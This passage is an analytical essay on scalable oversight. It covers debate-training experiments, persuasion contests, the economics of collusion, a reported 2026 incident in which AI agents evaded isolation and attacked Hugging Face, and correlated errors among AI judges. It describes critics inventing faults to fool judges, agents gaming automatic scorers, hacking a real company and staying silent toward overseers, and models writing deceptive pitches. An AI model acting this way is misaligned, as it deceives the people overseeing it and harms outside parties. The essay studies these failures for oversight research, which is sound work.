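To test a larger gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's reliability then fell sooner in every arrangement. It held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the generator could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without it. In early tests with the normal judge, which was already reliable enough, letting the generator reply added nothing.

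However, the arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the generator used capital letters and accused the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after a rebuttal.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was very low at first, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic, because the reward for correct answers outweighed the instruction. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing errors during training and made the judge less reliable, although the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A written instruction is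 easier to train away than a goal that a model acquired in earlier training, which they did not test.

### How the critic learned to fool the judge

The result depends on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, report that the generator's accuracy collapsed. They note that the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the generator must write a solution that will survive any attack.

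A critic that wins too often leaves the generator with little to learn from. Training compares several solutions to the same problem and favours those with higher rewards. Suppose the judge votes for correct solutions 30 per cent of the time and for wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. The judge is bad, but correct solutions still get higher rewards on average, so the generator can improve. If the critic pushes both figures close to zero, correct and wrong solutions get almost the same reward and the generator learns almost nothing. Training without a critic can fail in the same way if the judge approves nearly everything.

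Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Training went similarly at all three lengths, so the 50-word limit did not visibly reduce accuracy on these problems. At 150 words, the critic already wrote more aggressively and sometimes dominated.

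A word limit would do more harm when errors take longer to explain. A critic can report a mistake in arithmetic in one sentence, but even 150 words may be too few to show how many small faults add up, and the judge will then side with the generator. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. A developer would have to find each weakness and add a rule against exploiting it, which is harder without true answers to reveal failures.

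The critic did not become honest within the limit either. It often found steps that the generator had skipped, but it also objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. In most runs Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward of 1 − r favored only rejections, and it learned to follow the reward instead of the instruction.

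Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because they discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the aim is a better delegate, but a principal who wants a second opinion while the delegate is at work could not rely on a critic trained this way, since it would object to nearly everything.

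It may also be hard to train a critic to lead a judge to the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to the true answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

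Other designs don't reward the critic just for persuading the judge. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a specific requirement that the answer probably violates, and an outside validator checks whether it does. An invented fault therefore earns no reward if the validator can check the requirement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and the revised answer improves in that respect. This removes the incentive to nitpick, but the critic and generator are no longer strictly opposed, so a deal between them could benefit both.

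### Why other experiments came out differently

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The generator's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and reward hacking got worse over time. Both experiments used maths problems, a weaker AI judge and a comparison without a critic.

One likely reason for the difference is how hard the problems were. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, which their model and the judge had both largely mastered before training began. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has few real errors to report, and it can raise its reward mainly by inventing some. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the generator still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at its peak, so the critic could earn reward by finding real errors.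 They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. The two results are closer than they appear, though, since Kenton's critic also fooled the judge until the word limit stopped it.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that training the critic may not be necessary. Without training any models, its researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model acted as judge and scored every pair. They then calculated how accurate the generator would be if it could submit whichever of up to 20 solutions the judge scored highest, with the critic choosing its critiques in a similar way. This imitates the pressure of training with less computation, although adding rebuttals still took about 52,500 model calls per question.

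On programming questions with no critic, choosing the solution that the judge liked best made accuracy worse. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made almost no further difference on programming questions, formal proofs or visual puzzles. On the puzzles, choosing the judge's favourite solution raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

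In the preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. The difference in methods may explain the different results. Choosing among 50 solutions, as Arcadia Alignment did, can find only what the model would already have written, one question at a time, so the generator never learns a trick that works on every question or a way to get past a particular critic. Over a long training run it can learn both, while the critic stays the same. Someone who asks an AI system for several answers and keeps the one that best survives criticism is closer to Arcadia Alignment's case, and an ordinary critic may be enough. A developer who trains on the verdicts is closer to the Google DeepMind experiment.

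Arcadia Alignment's finding about the critic is also uncertain. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and its researchers say they cannot tell from the results whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The method becomes noisier as the critic gets more choice, so it could easily miss a small benefit. The critics also had to write without private reasoning. They often named several nonexistent faults before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them.

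Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the prover's claims often had little to do with the question. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. But their main models had only about a billion parameters, and the prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a capable model could learn the protocol. It still illustrates why a safety case needs evidence that training converges.

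### Competing for an audience

Many AI systems will compete for people's approval with no critic present. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty people who chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In the version reported below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked each message for false claims against the original description or article.

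In the abstract they presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods. The table pairs each gain with the deception measured in the same model, trained the same way.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | After training | Extra points of deception per point gained |
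|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 0.5 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 0.3 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.4 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −0.9 |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The percentage increases look dramatic because the starting rates were low. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media reported in the abstract, for example, is a change from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in every hundred. The last column is only a rough guide, because some of the changes are tiny. Qwen gained almost no sales, and the rise in Llama's deceptive pitches is smaller than the variation between repeated measurements of the untrained model.

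The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies, training again produced more persuasive messages. On average, false claims in sales pitches rose by 18 per cent, but disinformation in election messages did not change. Populist rhetoric rose with both audiences. The persuasive gains carried over to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested, where participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test did not measure whether false claims caused the preference.

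In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A debate critic with access to the description would have gained by pointing this out. In the sales contest, nobody had a reason to, because both writers were promoting the same product and so were biased in the same direction. Neither writer saw the other's message, and the audience could not check the claims because it saw only the messages. El and Zou think real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

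Kenton and colleagues tried a similar contest with maths problems, showing the judge two solutions and rewarding whichever it preferred. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Choosing between two competitors therefore did not protect the judge when neither competitor gained by finding fault with the other's work.

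## Observations of collusion and shared errors among AI agents

A critic may fail to object to a delegate's mistake because it gains by staying silent, which is collusion, or because it made the same mistake. Either way, the principal sees an answer that nobody has objected to. A larger reward for exposing mistakes may break up the collusion, but it does not help a critic that cannot see the mistake.

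### What it costs to buy silence

Economists studied collusion in organisations where a supervisor watches a worker for the owner. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions inside such an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

Suppose the minister hires an inspector to watch the roads agency, and the agency gains 100 from a padded contract if nobody exposes it. The agency will pay the inspector up to 100 to keep quiet. But part of a secret payment is usually lost, because neither side can take the other to court and they may have to pay in favours instead of money. If 20 per cent is lost, the inspector receives at most 80, so the minister can prevent the deal by paying the inspector more than 80 for exposing the contract. In general, if the agency gains G and a share k of any payment is lost, the reward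 must exceed (1 − k)G.

Fining the agency raises the reward needed to keep an inspector from taking a bribe. With a fine of 50 for an exposed abuse, the agency would pay up to 150 for silence, of which the inspector would receive 120, so the reward has to exceed 120. Adding a second inspector instead lowers the reward needed, because the agency has to bribe both out of the same 100. At least one of them then receives no more than 40, so a reward just above 40 is enough.

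The agency could also pay the inspector not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose that looking costs the inspector 5 and uncovers the abuse half the time. The agency gains 50 on average if nobody looks, so it can get at most 40 to the inspector. An inspector who looks expects half the reward minus 5, so the reward must exceed 90 to prevent the deal. If looking cost 1 and uncovered the abuse nine times in ten, a reward of about 81 would be enough. This fits the paper's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information.

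The 20 per cent loss is an assumption, and later research examined where such losses come from. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives them from the supervisor's dislike of risk in Tirole's model and finds that they vary with the stakes. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied colluders who keep secrets from each other. An inspector who doesn't know how much the agency stands to gain may demand too much, and the deal falls through. Two copies of one AI model would probably lose less in this way, because each can predict the other well.

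Agents that share a goal may not need a deal. If the inspector wants the padded contract to go ahead as much as the agency does, silence is worth 100 to the inspector without any payment. Nothing is lost in a transfer, and the minister has no message to intercept. To get a report, she now has to offer something the inspector values at more than 100. A developer can reward an AI critic for winning during training, but a critic that also acquired other goals might care more about those. The risk is greatest when the same model plays both sides, as in several of the debate experiments. A shared goal also violates the weighted-average condition that Collina and colleagues rely on.

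### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a place where they could leave messages for each other. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

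Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given an impossible task looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

The incident shows that agents can cooperate to their own detriment without payment, but not that rival advocates would collude, because nobody had set these agents up as opponents. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments whose results only others could use. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride on the work of others. The sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because agents that wanted volunteers looked for ones that had little time left or believed their tasks were already lost. One volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near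 zero. Sacrifice rational." But that agent still had a very large budget left, and others had to persuade it.

The agents rarely acted as a check on one another. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' work for any attempt to alert a person. They found that three to six agents considered it and none tried. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

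If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about 1 in 170,000. Since they did all stay silent, either each agent's chance of reporting was much smaller or their choices were far from independent. About 95 per cent of them were copies of a single model that OpenAI had not released, so a principal who counted on at least one agent to speak up would have had far fewer than 1,200 separate chances.

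In one case, an agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. It dropped the idea after one objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But the same agents went on with the attack, so the restraint covered only what another agent happened to object to.

The counts of messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model doing the analysis made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out. They were principals who depended on an AI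 checker closely related to the agents it was checking.

### Teams that ignore their own objectors

Sharing an assignment can make agents ineffective reviewers of each other's work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared one AI agent with a team of agents built from the same model. The comparison used ten business-consulting tasks based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, and two software tasks in which the most profitable solution did harm.

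In one consulting task, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. Claude Opus 4.1 working alone refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory lending. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team's proposals scored 0.8 out of 1 for business value and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent's scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics. The ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows Anthropic's published principles for its models.

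Refusals explain only about a fifth of the overall difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72.

The records show that agents ignored some objections and never raised others. In the consulting teams, agents with narrow jobs ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, each agent needed another's approval for its work. One agent building a news recommender proposed a strategy that spread as much misinformation as possible. Its reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues report that adding simple review steps did not close the gap between teams and single agents.

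These records show no sign that the agents agreed to collude. The agents had the same business goal, nobody rewarded them for finding fault, and most saw only part of the problem. A critic in a debate differs on each of these points, so the study is better evidence about review inside a cooperative team than about rival advocates.

The effect also depends on the model. The table shows how much lower the ethics score was for a team than for a single agent.

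| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the difference almost vanished on two kinds of task and did not change on the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. That is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

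### Critics that miss the same faults

Suppose that two critics, with no contact and no common aim, each miss 20 per cent of a delegate's faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the figure is 20 per cent and the second critic adds nothing. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the figure is

0.04 + 0.16ρ.

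Two studies measured how strongly errors correlate among AI models that judge other systems' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. The table applies these figures to the two critics.

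| Correlation between the critics' misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.24 (different models) | 7.8% |
| 0.37 (same model, different random seed) | About 10% |
| 0.39 (average pair in the panel of nine) | 10.2% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

A second critic cuts missed faults by roughly half at the correlations these studies found, but would cut them by four fifths if its errors were independent of the first critic's.

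Each added judge helps less than the last. The votes of k judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ carry about as much information as those of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 independent judges, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

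A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a set with more possible answers, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

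Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure of similarity counts only agreement beyond what would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In that case, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions.

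Part of this trend may come from the questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the right one, and their agreement will count as a shared error. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. These effects matter more as models improve, because genuine mistakes become rarer. However, neither study gives a reason to expect errors to become less alike, and both predate the most capable models of autumn 2026.

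Shared errors also distort the verdicts of AI judges. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. Such a judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong, so a more capable delegate loses marks on the questions where it knows more than the judge.

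Correlations between models' errors are highest in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasters can share errors without making any mistake in reasoning. If an event had a 20 per cent chance and then happened, two perfect forecasters would both be off by 80 points. The comparison with people suggests that the models' forecasts are unusually alike, but 0.77 overstates how far they share mistakes in reasoning.

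A critic can still be useful when it is similar to the model it criticises. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped weaker judges even though they were copies of the models they criticised.

To tell shared error from collusion, a principal can plant known faults in a delegate's work and compare how often two critics miss the same ones when the delegate or the critics stand to gain and when they do not. If both critics miss 10 per cent of the faults in either case, the likely cause is a shared weakness. If the figure rises to 18 per cent only when the delegate or the critics stand to gain, collusion becomes more likely. A critic that recognised the planted faults as a test could pass it and collude later.

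### Whether developers can keep agents from colluding

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argues that AI systems can be kept from colluding if they are diverse, have separate histories and exchange only narrow messages. Systems trained differently are less likely to have the same goals. Systems with no common past cannot rely on a record of kept promises, and systems that can send only an answer and a critique have little room to bargain. If such measures raised the share lost in a side deal from 20 to 90 per cent, the reward for exposing an abuse worth 100 would need to exceed only 10, instead of 80.

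A conspiracy also needs every member to keep quiet. If each of ten critics has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing an abuse, all ten stay silent only 11 per cent of the time. If the critics are copies that always decide alike, all ten stay silent 80 per cent of the time.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard Drexler's conditions are to maintain. It does not refute him, because those conditions were not met. OpenAI intended the agents to exchange no information, but some had been using a message board. On 6 July the company replaced the system that held the board, which erased the messages. Two days later other agents set up a new board, and more than fifty were using it within three hours.

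The agents' histories were not fully separate either. Most of the agents came from the same training, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. They also built up a common history during the incident. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that second agent then directed the work of many others.

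The incident provides little evidence about diversity, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, but they came from the same developer. The studies of shared errors are more informative and partly support Drexler's argument. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were less correlated between different models than between two versions of one model, but changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed did not remove the correlation.

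A principal may therefore have to choose between a more capable critic and one whose errors overlap less with the other critic's. In the example of two critics that each miss 20 per cent of faults, two different models whose misses have a correlation of 0.24 would together miss 7.8 per cent. Replacing one of them with a critic that misses 30 per cent, but whose misses are unrelated to the other's, would lower this to 6 per cent. Such a critic may be hard to find among models trained on much the same text.

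The Hugging Face agents also lacked the reason to expose each other that a debate is meant to provide. The instructions that Wijk and colleagues describe offered no reward for reporting another agent, so the incident cannot show how many of the 1,200 would have done so for a reward.
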